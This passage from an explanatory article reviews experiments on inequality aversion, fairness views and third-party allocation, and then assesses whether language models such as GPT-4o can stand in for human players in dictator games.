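To separate the two, an experimenter needs a choice in which helping someone makes the payments less equal. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, which also appeared in 2002, built many such choices into 29 games played by 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley. Their model gives player B, who decides last, a weighted average of the two payments:

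value to B = (1 − w) × B's payoff + w × A's payoff

The weight w is ρ (rho) when B has more than A and σ (sigma) when B has less. It falls by θ (theta) if A has treated B badly. Without θ, Fehr and Schmidt's two-player formula is a special case where ρ = β and σ = −α. Both ρ and σ are zero if B is selfish, and negative if B is competitive and wants to beat A.

The disagreement is about people who have less than the other player. If they dislike inequality, σ is negative, and they want the richer player to have less. Charness and Rabin proposed instead that people have "social-welfare preferences", meaning they want everyone to have more and care most about whoever has least. Both weights are then positive, with ρ larger than σ.

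In one game, B received 400 units of laboratory money either way and decided whether A got 400 or 750. (A hundred units were worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.) Someone who minded even slightly having less than A would have chosen 400, but 69% gave A the 750. This rules out envy for most of the players, but a selfish person had no reason to prefer either option, so choosing 750 isn't good evidence of kindness.

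In a second game, B could choose 400 units each, or take 375 and let A have 750. About half (48% in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley) gave up the 25 units, which left them both poorer and behind A. No positive value of α can explain this choice. Charness and Rabin's model can explain it with any σ above 1/15, because σ times the resulting gap of 375 must exceed the 25 units B gives up.

The same pattern held more widely. People took 35% of their opportunities to make a sacrifice that fitted social-welfare preferences but not a dislike of inequality, and only 8% of the opposite kind. Charness and Rabin concluded that people care more about raising the total payoff and helping the worst-off than about reducing inequality. They also warned that sacrifices that reduced inequality cost more on average in their games, so the comparison somewhat favours their own theory.

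Their estimates for the average player are also less clear-cut than their conclusion. When they fitted one set of weights to everybody and ignored how A had behaved, ρ was about 0.42 and σ was indistinguishable from zero. On average, people cared a good deal about the other player when they were ahead, and neither wished that player well nor resented them when they were behind. But σ could easily average out near zero even if some people want a richer player to have more and others want them to have less.

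Charness and Rabin's participants were also mostly students, and those in Barcelona mostly studied economics or business. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) compare student samples with broader samples of the population. The studies all used Rudolf Kerschbamer's test, in which people repeatedly choose between an equal division and an unequal one that puts them either ahead or behind. Between 7% and 12% of students disliked inequality in both positions, compared with 23% to 68% of people in the broader samples. Selfish people made up 29% to 58% of students but only 5% to 20% of the broader samples. Charness and Rabin may well have been right about their students and still have underestimated how much other people care about equality.

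### How large are alpha and beta?

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The pooled α was 0.47, with a 95% chance that the true average lies between 0.30 and 0.64. The pooled β was 0.33, with a 95% range of 0.27 to 0.40. Researchers have since estimated α and β for language models.

These averages don't describe a typical dictator. Someone with a β of 0.33 would keep all the money in an ordinary dictator game or when the multiplier was 0.25, and would give $25 of $100 when it was 3. The 28% that dictators give in practice comes from people whose β is well above the average and from people who don't follow the formula.

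The estimates also vary widely. About 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative, meaning that people in those samples, on average, didn't mind being behind or even liked others to have more. The median α was only 0.12, far below the pooled figure. Where a study estimated both numbers, α was larger than β only about 40% of the time, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed it always would be. Chance differences between samples accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either number, and the rest came from real differences between studies and between estimates within the same study.

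The pooled values also depend on the method. Fehr and Charness report a version of the same analysis with 297 estimates, in which α is 0.53. When Nunnari and Pozzi adjusted for the possibility that researchers publish some results more readily than others, α fell to 0.34 and β rose to 0.40. They found no significant difference in either number between students and other people. This is hard to reconcile with the contrast that Fehr and Charness draw, but only about a quarter of Nunnari and Pozzi's studies included anyone other than students.

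The kind of game made the largest difference to α. It averaged about 0.83 in games where both players make decisions, such as the ultimatum game, and about 0.24 in games where one person chooses between divisions. β was lower in the first kind of game (about 0.23) than in the second (0.37). If α measured only how much people dislike having less than someone else, it shouldn't depend much on whether the other person had made a decision.

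Two experiments suggest that people with no complaint against the other player have a very low α. In their last session, Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students fixed divisions of tokens and let them choose how much a token was worth, from zero to ten cents. In the most unfavourable division, the student had 10 tokens and the other person had 130. Each extra cent of value earned the student 10 cents and put them another $1.20 behind, so by Fehr and Schmidt's formula anyone with an α above 1/12 should have set the value at zero. Eight students reduced the value in at least one division, but only one ever reduced it to zero.

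Charness and Rabin gave 36 people a choice between taking 200 units while player A got 800, and leaving both players with nothing. A responder faces the same choice after a low offer in an ultimatum game, except that here nobody had made the offer. All 36 took the 200. The values of α that Fehr and Schmidt had fitted to ultimatum games imply that 70% of people would choose nothing for both.

### Intentions matter as well as outcomes

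The main objection to formulas of this kind is that people also respond to how the other person has behaved. Someone who refuses $2 out of $10 may be punishing a greedy proposer, and might accept the same $2 if the split had been set by chance. A formula based only on final payments can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers who fit it to refusals mistake anger at the proposer for a dislike of getting less than the other person.

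Charness and Rabin tested this by repeating B's choice between 400 units each and 750 for A with 375 for B. In some versions, A could first take a different division or leave the decision to B. If A left it to B, B faced the same two options, whatever A had given up.

| What A gave up to let B decide | B sacrificed to help A, Barcelona | B sacrificed to help A, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because A had no decision to make | 48% | 50% |
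| 550 units for each player | 7% | 18% |
| 725 to 800 units for A and nothing for B | 38% | 39% |

In the second row, A has turned down a good and equal division for a chance at 750, leaving B with at most 400. Most of B's willingness to help A disappears. Charness and Rabin call this concern withdrawal, because people stop making sacrifices for someone who has acted selfishly. No fixed values of α and β, or of ρ and σ, can account for the drop, since the final payments on offer haven't changed.

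Kindness had a weaker effect. In the third row, A had given up a large payment and B was sure to gain, but B was no more likely to make the sacrifice than when A had done nothing. But kindness did seem to reduce envy. When B could hold A down to 400 units at no cost, 31% of Bs did so if A had made no decision, compared with only 6% after A had given up 750 units to let B choose. The first figure comes from Berkeley and the second from Barcelona, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

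People also rarely paid to punish in these games. When A had passed up an equal division, only 9% to 12% of players in B's role chose to leave both players with nothing rather than take 200 and let A have 800. That is a much lower rate of refusal than in many ultimatum games. This may be because B had to decide before learning what A had done, and a hypothetical insult may provoke people less than a real one.

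More direct evidence comes from the ultimatum game itself. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) varied what else the proposer could have offered. Responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on the alternatives. If they had cared only about how much money each player would end up with, the alternatives would not have mattered.

Fehr and Schmidt accepted from the start that intentions matter. They left intentions out of their model because including them requires modeling what each player believes about the other, which makes a model much harder to apply, and the leading model of this kind at the time worked only for two players. Their simpler formula could cover markets and group projects as well as bargaining. Leaving out intentions matters less in dictator games than in ultimatum games, because the recipient makes no decision and so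 can't have treated the dictator badly.

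## How do people divide money between two others?

A dictator who gives away $2 of $10 may think $2 is a fair share, or may think half is fair but want to keep more. Third-party allocation rules out the second explanation because the allocator's own pay is fixed.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't work well for these choices, because it ignores the gap between the two people receiving the money. It averages the allocator's gaps with each of them before multiplying by α or β. Suppose an allocator who earns nothing divides $10 between two strangers. Giving everything to one of them has a value of

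0 − α × (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = −5α

and splitting the money evenly has a value of

0 − α × (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = −5α

The allocator should therefore be indifferent between 10/0 and 5/5, however much they dislike inequality. If α is positive, they would most prefer to destroy the money, because then both strangers would have nothing, just like the allocator.

The prediction also changes with the allocator's fee. An allocator paid $5 should prefer the even split, which leaves all three people with the same amount. One paid $20 should be indifferent again, because the gaps between the allocator and the two recipients add up to $30 under any division. But the fee has no obvious bearing on what two strangers deserve. Fehr and Schmidt designed the formula for people whose own money is at stake, and a theory of third-party allocation needs a different basis.

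### Dividing what other people have earned

*Fair Shares* (Konow, 2000) compared how people with and without a stake made the same kind of decision. Students at Loyola Marymount University folded letters and put them into envelopes. Konow paired each student with another in a different room and credited both students' earnings to a joint account. In some sessions, one member of the pair then divided the account as a dictator. In others, a student who had folded no letters divided it for a flat fee of $5.

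Konow also varied why one worker had earned more than the other. In one version, everyone had five minutes and earned 50 cents per letter, so any difference in earnings came from how many letters each worker finished. In the other, everyone finished ten letters, but one member of each pair earned 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other 25 to 45 cents. In the instructions, Konow described this difference in rates as completely arbitrary.

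Konow expected people to follow what he called the accountability principle: reward people for what they can influence and ignore what they can't. Under this principle,

fair share of the account = own letters ÷ letters finished by the pair

A worker who finished 12 of 20 letters should get 60% of the money. If two workers finished ten each, each should get half, whatever their rates.

The students without a stake mostly followed this rule. When the rates were arbitrary, 87.5% split the money exactly evenly. When the number of letters differed, 46% gave exactly proportional shares and many others came close. Konow suspected that some students had avoided the exact shares because the form showed what each worker had earned, and copying those figures felt too obvious. With a new form that showed only the pair's total earnings, exact matches rose to 79%.

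Dictators took more than the rule allowed. They kept 64% on average when their letters entitled them to 52%, and 59% when both workers had finished ten letters. Only 24 to 36 people made each kind of decision, but the differences between dictators and third parties were statistically significant.

Konow then asked the 36 dictators in the arbitrary-rate version, who had all received the higher rate, to divide the earnings of two strangers, one with the high rate and one with the low rate. Dictators who had taken more than half for themselves had kept 73% on average. They gave the high-rate stranger 59%, although they gained nothing by it. Konow thinks they had partly convinced themselves that people with a higher rate deserved more money. One of them wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

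They may instead have wanted to look consistent, since the experimenter knew their earlier choices. Konow acknowledges that the choices don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a third-party allocator who recently had a stake in a similar decision is not neutral.

### Equality, the total and the worst-off

Konow's third parties received none of the money they divided. Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), made the allocator one of three people with different incomes. In most of the games, the allocator's own income was the same under every option, but it could be the highest, the middle or the lowest of the three, so formulas like Fehr and Schmidt's can be used to predict the allocator's choice.

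The participants were first-year economics and business students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each chose one of three divisions, and the experimenters later drew lots to decide whose choice would count. The table shows four of the games, with payments in German marks (each worth about 50 US cents). The allocator's own payment is in the middle of each set.

| Allocator's position | Option A | Option B | Option C | Share choosing A, B and C |
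|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 21 / 12 / 3 | 17 / 12 / 4 | 13 / 12 / 5 | 40%, 17%, 43% |
| Middle | 16 / 8 / 5 | 13 / 8 / 3 | 10 / 8 / 1 | 70%, 27%, 3% |
| Richest | 11 / 12 / 2 | 8 / 12 / 3 | 5 / 12 / 4 | 27%, 20%, 53% |
| Poorest | 14 / 4 / 5 | 11 / 4 / 6 | 8 / 4 / 7 | 60%, 7%, 33% |

In the second game, option A is better for both of the other people. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts option C, which brings the richest person's payment closest to the allocator's, but only one student in 30 chose it. In the third game, the formula predicts A, but most students chose C, which lowers the total from 25 to 21 marks and doubles the poorest person's payment.

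In the last game, concern for the worst-off can't affect the choice, because the allocator is the worst-off and gets 4 marks whichever option they choose. Option A gives the largest total, and option C gives the smallest gaps between the allocator and the others. Most students chose A. In the first game, the option with the largest total and the option that is best for the poorest person are at opposite ends of the range, and almost equal numbers of students chose each.

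Engelmann and Strobel concluded that people cared mainly about efficiency, meaning the total paid to everyone, and about whoever had least. In a variant of the second game, 77% of allocators still chose A when it reduced their own payment from 9 marks to 7, so people weren't just choosing carelessly because their own pay wasn't at stake.

In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) objected that economics students are unusually fond of efficiency. They repeated the first type of game (with the allocator paid 9 marks instead of 12) and the last game with a wider range of people. In the last game, 58% of economics and business students in Munich chose the largest total, compared with 25% of students in other subjects. Most of the other students (54%) chose the most equal option. The same contrast appeared in Zurich, where the non-economists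 included bank employees who had never been to college. Political views made almost no difference, but women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose equality.

The objection also applies to the statistics. When the allocator's own payment is fixed, any two of the total, the gap above the allocator and the gap below determine the third, so a regression can't include all three. Fehr and colleagues point out that which motive looks unimportant depends on which variable the researcher leaves out.

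In their later survey, Engelmann and Strobel replied that their students had been in class for only two or three weeks, so any difference must come from who chooses to study economics, not from the teaching. They also noted that Charness and Rabin's Berkeley participants were not economics students and still cared about the total and the worst-off person. In another experiment they describe, Linda Kamas and Anne Preston found that differences between fields of study came mostly from most economics students being male. Gender can't be the whole explanation in Munich and Zurich, because Fehr and colleagues controlled for it and economists were still about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the equal option.

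The equal choice in the last game could have more than one motive, however. Option C leaves the two other people with 8 and 7 marks, while option A leaves them with 14 and 5. Someone who cares only about the gap between those two, and not about being behind them, would also choose C. So would someone who values a mark for the poorer of the two at more than three times a mark for the richer, since moving from A to C takes six marks from the richer and gives two to the poorer. The non-economists clearly wanted more equality than Engelmann and Strobel's students, but not necessarily the self-centred kind in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

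### Luck or performance?

In those games, nobody had done anything to earn a larger payment. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), combined paid work with third-party allocation to find out which inequalities Americans and Norwegians consider fair. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, completed short assignments for a fee of $2 and the chance of more. They didn't know in advance what an assignment would pay.
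2. The researchers paired the workers and provisionally assigned $6 to one and nothing to the other. The workers knew how the money would be assigned, but not who had received it.
3. A stranger from the general population of the United States or Norway saw the result and could redistribute the money. There were 1,000 of these allocators in each country, and each decided for one pair.
4. The workers received whatever the allocator had chosen.

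Each allocator faced one of three versions. In the luck version, a lottery decided which worker got the $6. In the performance version, the more productive worker got it. In both, the allocator could move any whole number of dollars at no cost. In the cost version, a lottery also decided the winner, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the other worker gained. The allocator could choose 6/0, 4/1, 2/2 or 0/3, so an even split destroyed a third of the money.

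Allocators didn't know the workers' nationality, so they had no reason to favour compatriots. Because the workers hadn't known what the task would pay, a generous allocation couldn't have weakened anyone's incentive to work.

The researchers looked for three fairness views. Egalitarians think workers should receive the same amount regardless of how the inequality arose. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. Libertarians, in the sense used here, accept inequality from either source and leave the money where it is.

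No allocator saw more than one version, so a single choice often can't reveal someone's view. An even split after a lottery could come from an egalitarian or a meritocrat. The researchers therefore estimated the share of each view by comparing groups:

- **Egalitarians:** the share who split evenly in the performance version.
- **Libertarians:** the share who left everything with the winner in the luck version.
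- **Meritocrats:** the share who gave more to the better worker in the performance version, minus the share who gave more to the winner in the luck version.

The subtraction works only if everyone who would favour a lottery winner would also favour the better worker. Meritocrats are then the only people who divide the money equally when luck determines who earns more but unequally when performance does. In the United States, about 84% favoured the better worker and about 46% favoured the lottery winner, so roughly 38% are meritocrats.

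| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split evenly after a difference in performance | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Split evenly after a lottery, with a cost | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Estimated egalitarians | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Estimated meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Estimated libertarians | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Other views | 17.8% | 8.1% |

The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had about twice as many libertarians and Norway about twice as many egalitarians. Almås and colleagues measured inequality as the difference between the workers' payments divided by their total, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when one worker gets everything. Across all versions, Americans left an average inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. This gap is larger than the one between conservatives and others within either country. In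 the United States, conservatives left 0.51 and others 0.40.

It's striking that over half of Americans still split the money evenly when this destroyed a third of it. In the researchers' model, an allocator gives the worker without earnings a share y of the money to maximise

−(w ÷ 2) × (y − m)² − c × y

where m is the share the allocator thinks is fair, w is the weight they put on fairness and c is the cost of redistribution. The best choice is

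y = m − c ÷ w

When redistribution is free, c is zero and the allocator chooses the share they think is fair. A cost should lower the share they choose, especially if they put little weight on fairness, but introducing one hardly changed anyone's choices. It raised average inequality by 0.01 in the United States and 0.05 in Norway. Replacing luck with performance raised it by 0.20 and 0.15, respectively.

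The limited options may hide some of the cost's effect. Suppose an allocator thinks half is fair, but the cost makes 40% their ideal choice. In the cost version, the worker without earnings could get only 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of what remained. The allocator would choose 50%, the closest option to 40%, and appear not to care about the cost. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that an exactly equal split has a special appeal, but none of their games offered one. This could help explain why their participants cared more about the total, as could the fact that the participants studied economics.

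The American results also look very different from Konow's, where seven in eight third parties corrected an arbitrary difference. This may be partly because Konow's allocators were students at one university. It may also be because the letter-folders' money was in a joint account, so splitting it evenly took nothing from anyone. In the later experiment, one worker already had a provisional claim to the $6, and some allocators may have been reluctant to interfere.

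### Luck and performance in sixty countries

Results from two rich countries can't show whether the preference for rewarding performance is universal. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which contain about 80% of the world's population (AlphaGalileo, *Luck or merit?*). The polling company Gallup carried out the fieldwork in 2018 (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*), and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the results in September 2026.

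Allocators could leave the $6 with one worker, divide it $4.50/$1.50, or split it evenly, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. In the cost version, half of whatever the allocator took from the richer worker was lost, so the choices were $6/$0, $3.60/$1.20 and $2/$2.

| Version | Average inequality across countries |
|---|---|
| Luck, free to redistribute | 0.366 |
| Luck, costly to redistribute | 0.417 |
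| Performance, free to redistribute | 0.678 |

Basing earnings on performance instead of luck raised inequality by 0.312, about six times as much as introducing a cost of redistribution. The rest of the world resembles the United States and Norway in this respect. Most allocators seem to have cared much more about how the inequality arose than about the trade-off between equality and efficiency that economists often use to describe redistribution.

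People in different countries disagreed mainly about luck. Norwegians left less inequality than people anywhere else and usually split a lottery winner's money between the two people. Chinese allocators left the most inequality and often let the winner keep everything. Science Norway reports that the libertarian view was most common in China and India, while the meritocratic view was more typical of rich Western countries, including Norway, Canada and Australia. Ingvild Almås told AlphaGalileo that meritocratic views were common mainly in democracies that were richer, more equal and more individualistic. These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters.

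People may leave a lottery winner's money alone without thinking that the winner deserves it. Both workers had the same chance, and some people may regard any result of a fair lottery as fair. Engelmann and Strobel describe a voting experiment by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels in which people accepted unequal divisions more readily if they voted before a random draw assigned the roles. The word "luck" may also mean different things in different places. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that some cultures have no concept of luck and see a meaning in every event. Someone who thinks this way might see the lottery result as deserved, or at least as something they shouldn't overturn.

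A follow-up study by Tungodden, Alexander Cappelen and Ranveig Falch looked at whether these differences also apply to children. Adults in China and Norway divided rewards between pairs of children, some of them five years old. According to NHH's *Fair or Unfair?*, people in both countries were more willing to accept inequality from luck between adults than between children, especially in Norway. Tungodden said that Norwegians accepted almost none between children, while Chinese adults accepted almost as much between five-year-olds as between adults. The same person may therefore apply different standards depending on who receives the money.

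What people want governments to do depends on their beliefs about society as well as their views on fairness. A meritocrat has much more reason to support redistribution if they think the rich were lucky than if they think the rich worked hard. Almås and colleagues therefore also asked what people believed about inequality in their own societies. Across the world, people thought luck played a larger part than merit. They disagreed more about how costly redistribution is.

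Fairness views and beliefs about luck both helped to explain people's policy attitudes and how much governments redistribute. Concern about efficiency was less important. But these are comparisons between people and between countries, so they don't establish whether people build a welfare state because they dislike inequality or dislike inequality because they grew up in a welfare state.

### How far do these judgments reach?

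A worker who lost the $6 still had a $2 fee and presumably other income. An allocator who lets someone miss a bonus may strongly object to letting them go without food or medical care. However, in the 2020 experiment, Almås and colleagues found that people who left more inequality between the workers were also more likely to oppose equalising incomes in society, and this relationship was equally strong in both countries.

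The decision also cost the allocator nothing, so it is little evidence of what people would sacrifice for fairness. Almost all of Konow's third parties divided arbitrary earnings evenly, while many dictators facing the same facts took more than half. A voter who would raise taxes on a stranger but not on themselves could appear egalitarian in a third-party experiment.

The meaning of merit depended on what the experimenter chose to measure. In the 2020 experiment, it was productivity in a code-recognition task. Allocators learned which worker had done better, but not by how much, and they knew nothing about the workers' ability or effort. They therefore couldn't divide the money in proportion to the work, as Konow's allocators could. Someone who gave the better worker $5 might have given them $3.10 if they had known that the difference was tiny.

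Performance can depend on luck, and the evidence is mixed on whether people allow for this when they judge merit. Andre (2021) found that people don't correct for unequal circumstances, even though circumstances affect how hard people choose to work. The paper's explanation is that nobody knows what the disadvantaged worker would have done with a better chance. Dong, Huang and Lien (2022), in *They Never Had a Chance*, found that the source of a difference in performance does affect how people judge merit. People may make allowances for a disadvantage when its effect on the result is obvious, but not when they would have to guess how someone would have behaved without it.

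Outside the laboratory, people often don't know whether luck or performance caused an inequality. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that a meritocrat can then behave like someone with a different fairness view. Suppose one worker has earned more, which is some evidence of better work. A meritocrat who ignores this evidence will split the money evenly, like an egalitarian, while one who ignores how often luck decides earnings will treat the higher income as proof of merit and leave it alone, like a libertarian. The three views are easiest to tell apart when the experimenter tells people exactly why one person has more.

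## Can a language model stand in for human players?

Almås and colleagues used Gallup's interviewers to study how more than 65,000 people around the world divide $6. A language model can answer the same question thousands of times in an afternoon, and cheaply. If its answers resembled people's, researchers could test a design on the model first and pay human participants only for the versions that looked promising.

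The economist John Horton proposed using language models in place of human players in 2023, working with the now obsolete GPT-3, and has since redone the work on newer models with two colleagues. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. They argue that we can expect it to act like a person because developers train models to respond much as a person would, and because the training text contains many human discussions of prices, wages and bargains, along with much of published social science.

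They see a simulation as closer to economic theory than to data, because it suggests what people might do and an experiment with people then has to confirm it. They also propose using simulations to find out which details of the wording matter and how many participants a study will need. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company behind their simulation software.

### How researchers put a game to a model

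A model takes in text and returns text, so the experimenter has to write out the whole game. Standing instructions, such as "You are a human", go into the system prompt, and the rules follow. In the dictator game in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gives the model a sum between $5 and $15, and the model picks a whole-dollar gift from a list.

Many researchers give the model a persona. Phelps and Russell (2025), for example, told GPT-3.5 to play characters such as a "ruthless equities trader" or a "selfless philanthropist". Others build personas from census categories such as age, income and occupation.

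A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word, and near zero the model gives almost the same answer every time. Researchers therefore repeat the question, often hundreds of times, and study the distribution of answers. Repeating the question shows more precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but unlike testing more people, it adds no information about how people differ.

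Finally, a program has to find the decision in the model's reply. Researchers usually ask for a fixed format that labels each piece of information, such as JSON. They may also check that the model has understood the game. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* used comprehension questions like those that human participants answer. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, had models work out both players' payments and discarded every answer with a mistake. This left 96% of the answers from one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but only 5% from a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so the small model's results come from a small and unusual share of its answers.

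### Imitation, prediction and the model's own tendencies

A researcher can ask a model about the same $10 in three ways:

- "You are a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio. How much do you give?" This asks the model to imitate a person.
- "How many of 1,000 Americans would give nothing?" This asks it to predict what people do.
- "You have $10. How much do you give?" With no persona, this measures the model's own tendencies.

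A model's own choices, its predictions about people, and its choices when playing a character can all differ. A model might always split its own $10 evenly and still predict correctly that a third of people give nothing. Its even split is therefore not evidence about people, and playing a ruthless trader well doesn't make the model selfish. The study of GPT-3.5's advice measured something else, which was what the model would recommend to a human player.

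Horton and colleagues show how easily instructions change a model's choices. In dictator games taken from Charness and Rabin, models told to care only about equity chose the equal division, those told to care about efficiency chose the largest total, and those told to be self-interested took the most for themselves. This shows that models can follow such instructions, but not which instructions describe real people or how many people each one describes.

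### Predicting how much people give

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) gave three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat) the instructions for 108 dictator-game experiments from 38 papers and 12 countries. For each experiment, they asked the chatbots to predict how many of 1,000 people living in that country would make each choice. Bard and Bing often misread the prompt or repeated the same errors, so the main results are for GPT-4.

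To score the predictions, Capraro and colleagues sorted them into steps of 10% of the endowment. When GPT-4 gave one number for a range of gifts, they spread it evenly over the steps in that range. In one experiment, dictators found ten $1 bills in an envelope and left as many as they liked. GPT-4 predicted that 200 people would leave nothing, 300 would leave something less than half, 350 half, 100 more than half and 50 everything. Spreading these numbers evenly gives an average gift of 37.5% of the endowment.

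Ninety-four of the experiments were standard dictator games. The average gift row covers all 94, and the other rows cover the 41 for which the full distribution of choices was available.

| | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 games. It predicted peaks at nothing, half and everything, but was badly wrong about how many people belong at each. Its largest error was overestimating the share of people who give everything by 13 percentage points. This adds 13 points to the average gift, about as much as the whole overestimate, although predicting too few even splits offsets part of it. Guessing 28% every time, the average from Engel's meta-analysis, would have missed the overall average by about 2 points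 instead of 12.

Experimenters are often more interested in how a change to the game affects giving, and the results on this are more mixed. In eight of the games, dictators could also take money from the recipient. GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give and fewer would split evenly. However, it predicted that people would give 17.6% on average, when they actually took 16.7%.

Another six experiments offered all-or-nothing choices and differed only in the verb used to describe them. The share of people who chose the altruistic option ranged from 5% when the instructions used "boost" the recipient to 29% when they described the selfish option as "steal". GPT-4 correctly predicted the most altruism for "steal", but it predicted 36.8% for "boost", more than seven times the actual share.

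Capraro and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 learned this optimism from its training text or from later training, in which people rate a model's answers and may favor the nicer ones. They couldn't test either explanation. The bias was no smaller for experiments published before GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, even though GPT-4 may have seen some of them. According to Ma, a later version of the study found that GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, also overestimated altruism.

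### Do personas make a model give like a person?

Ma tested imitation as well as prediction, with GPT-4o and several open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families. Each trial used a new persona with a random age, gender, education, income, race, occupation and personality type, among other traits. The stakes varied from $10 to $100, the recipient could be a friend or a stranger, and in half the versions of the game the dictator could take money as well as give it. If personas worked, thousands of them should have produced roughly the range of behavior in a real population.

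Most of the models did not reproduce the spread of human choices. They usually gave either nothing or half, and rarely an amount in between. People also favor these two amounts, but many of Engel's dictators chose a different one. One of the Llama models came closest to the human spread, though it still differed noticeably.

Ma then looked at what made the models give more or less and compared the direction of 14 effects with earlier research on people. The largest Llama model matched 10 of them, and GPT-4o matched only two. When the models instead predicted what a person with those traits would do, GPT-4o matched four. Larger models weren't reliably better, and neither was DeepSeek-R1-70B, which reasons step by step before answering. Personas with higher incomes gave more in the Llama and Gemma families and less in Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5, so at least two of the four families must get the direction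 of the income effect wrong.

However, the count of matches may understate how closely GPT-4o resembles human players. Some of these effects, such as the gender gap, are tiny in people. A model that ignores gender is therefore nearly right, but Ma's test would still count it as a mismatch because its gender effect isn't statistically significant.

The models reproduced the effects of the situation better than the effects of a player's personal characteristics. Eight of the ten gave more to a stranger they would meet after the game, as people tend to, and most gave less in the version that allowed taking. A model can infer what is expected fairly directly from instructions about the game. With a description such as "Married, 45, works in retail", it has to fill in the connection to generosity from whatever it has learned about such people, which may be very little.

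### Describing motives instead of people

One way around this problem is to tell the model what the person wants. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, write prompts that describe motives and adjust them until the model's choices resemble human ones. But a prompt can match a set of data without capturing anything about people. If dictators with $20 gave between $6 and $9, the instruction to "randomly offer between $6 and $9" would reproduce their choices but make no sense in a $5 game. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both games.

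Their method for Charness and Rabin's games, using GPT-4o, went as follows:

1. They wrote a prompt with three motives from Charness and Rabin's theory: efficiency, self-interest and inequality aversion. Each had a strength from 1 to 10.
2. They created three simulated players with different strengths and had them play six dictator games, each with two options.
3. They compared the share of simulated players who chose each option with the share of people who had.
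4. A search program tried 20 sets of strengths and kept the one that came closest.
5. They tested this set on other games without changing it.

The winning set had one player with high scores for everything, one who cared little about anything and one who was almost entirely selfish. These scores are settings that happen to work in GPT-4o, not measurements of how strongly people hold each motive.

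The table shows the average error, meaning the gap between the share of people and the share of simulated players who chose an option. In the two-stage games, player A either takes a fixed division or leaves the choice to player B.

| Games | GPT-4o with no added instructions | Tuned players |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used for tuning | 42 points | 20 points |
| Twenty two-stage games, as player A | 52 points | 17 points |
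| Twenty two-stage games, as player B | 29 points | 15 points |
| Eight new three-player games | 26 points | 21 points |

The tuned players came clearly closer to the human results than the untuned model did, but the untuned model is a weak baseline. Guessing 50% for every decision in the two-stage games would miss Charness and Rabin's published results by about 21 points for player A and 27 for player B. GPT-4o without instructions did worse than this in both roles, while the tuned players did better, especially as player B.

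The three-player games are the best test, because Manning and Horton invented the payments and registered their predictions before 494 people played. Tuning reduced the error from 26 points to 21, and the tuned players did at least as well as the untuned model in five of the eight games. But people were fairly evenly divided in seven of these games and unanimous in the eighth. Guessing 50% every time would have been 50 points off in the unanimous game. Its average error would still have matched that of the tuned players if the other seven games had averaged a split of about 66 to 34, and would have been lower if those splits were closer to even.

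The theory still seems to matter. Manning and Horton repeated the tuning with three irrelevant traits: how much the player liked the sitcom *New Girl*, their passion for taxidermy and how well they could swim. No combination of scores improved on the untuned model in the original six games. This search had as many numbers to adjust as the earlier one, so the earlier improvement must have come from the motives, not from the tuning alone.

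### Simulated partisans

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) think the problem is the kind of model used. Developers first train a chat model such as GPT-4o to continue an enormous variety of human text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant. Moon and colleagues argue that the second stage replaces many human voices with a single agreeable one, so they used models that had gone through only the first.

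Moon and colleagues also gave their personas much more detail. The model wrote a life story for each persona by answering questions from a long interview. They then matched every participant in an earlier human experiment with the most similar persona. Their prompts gave the model the year and restated the persona's identity and political party, and they filtered out implausible answers.

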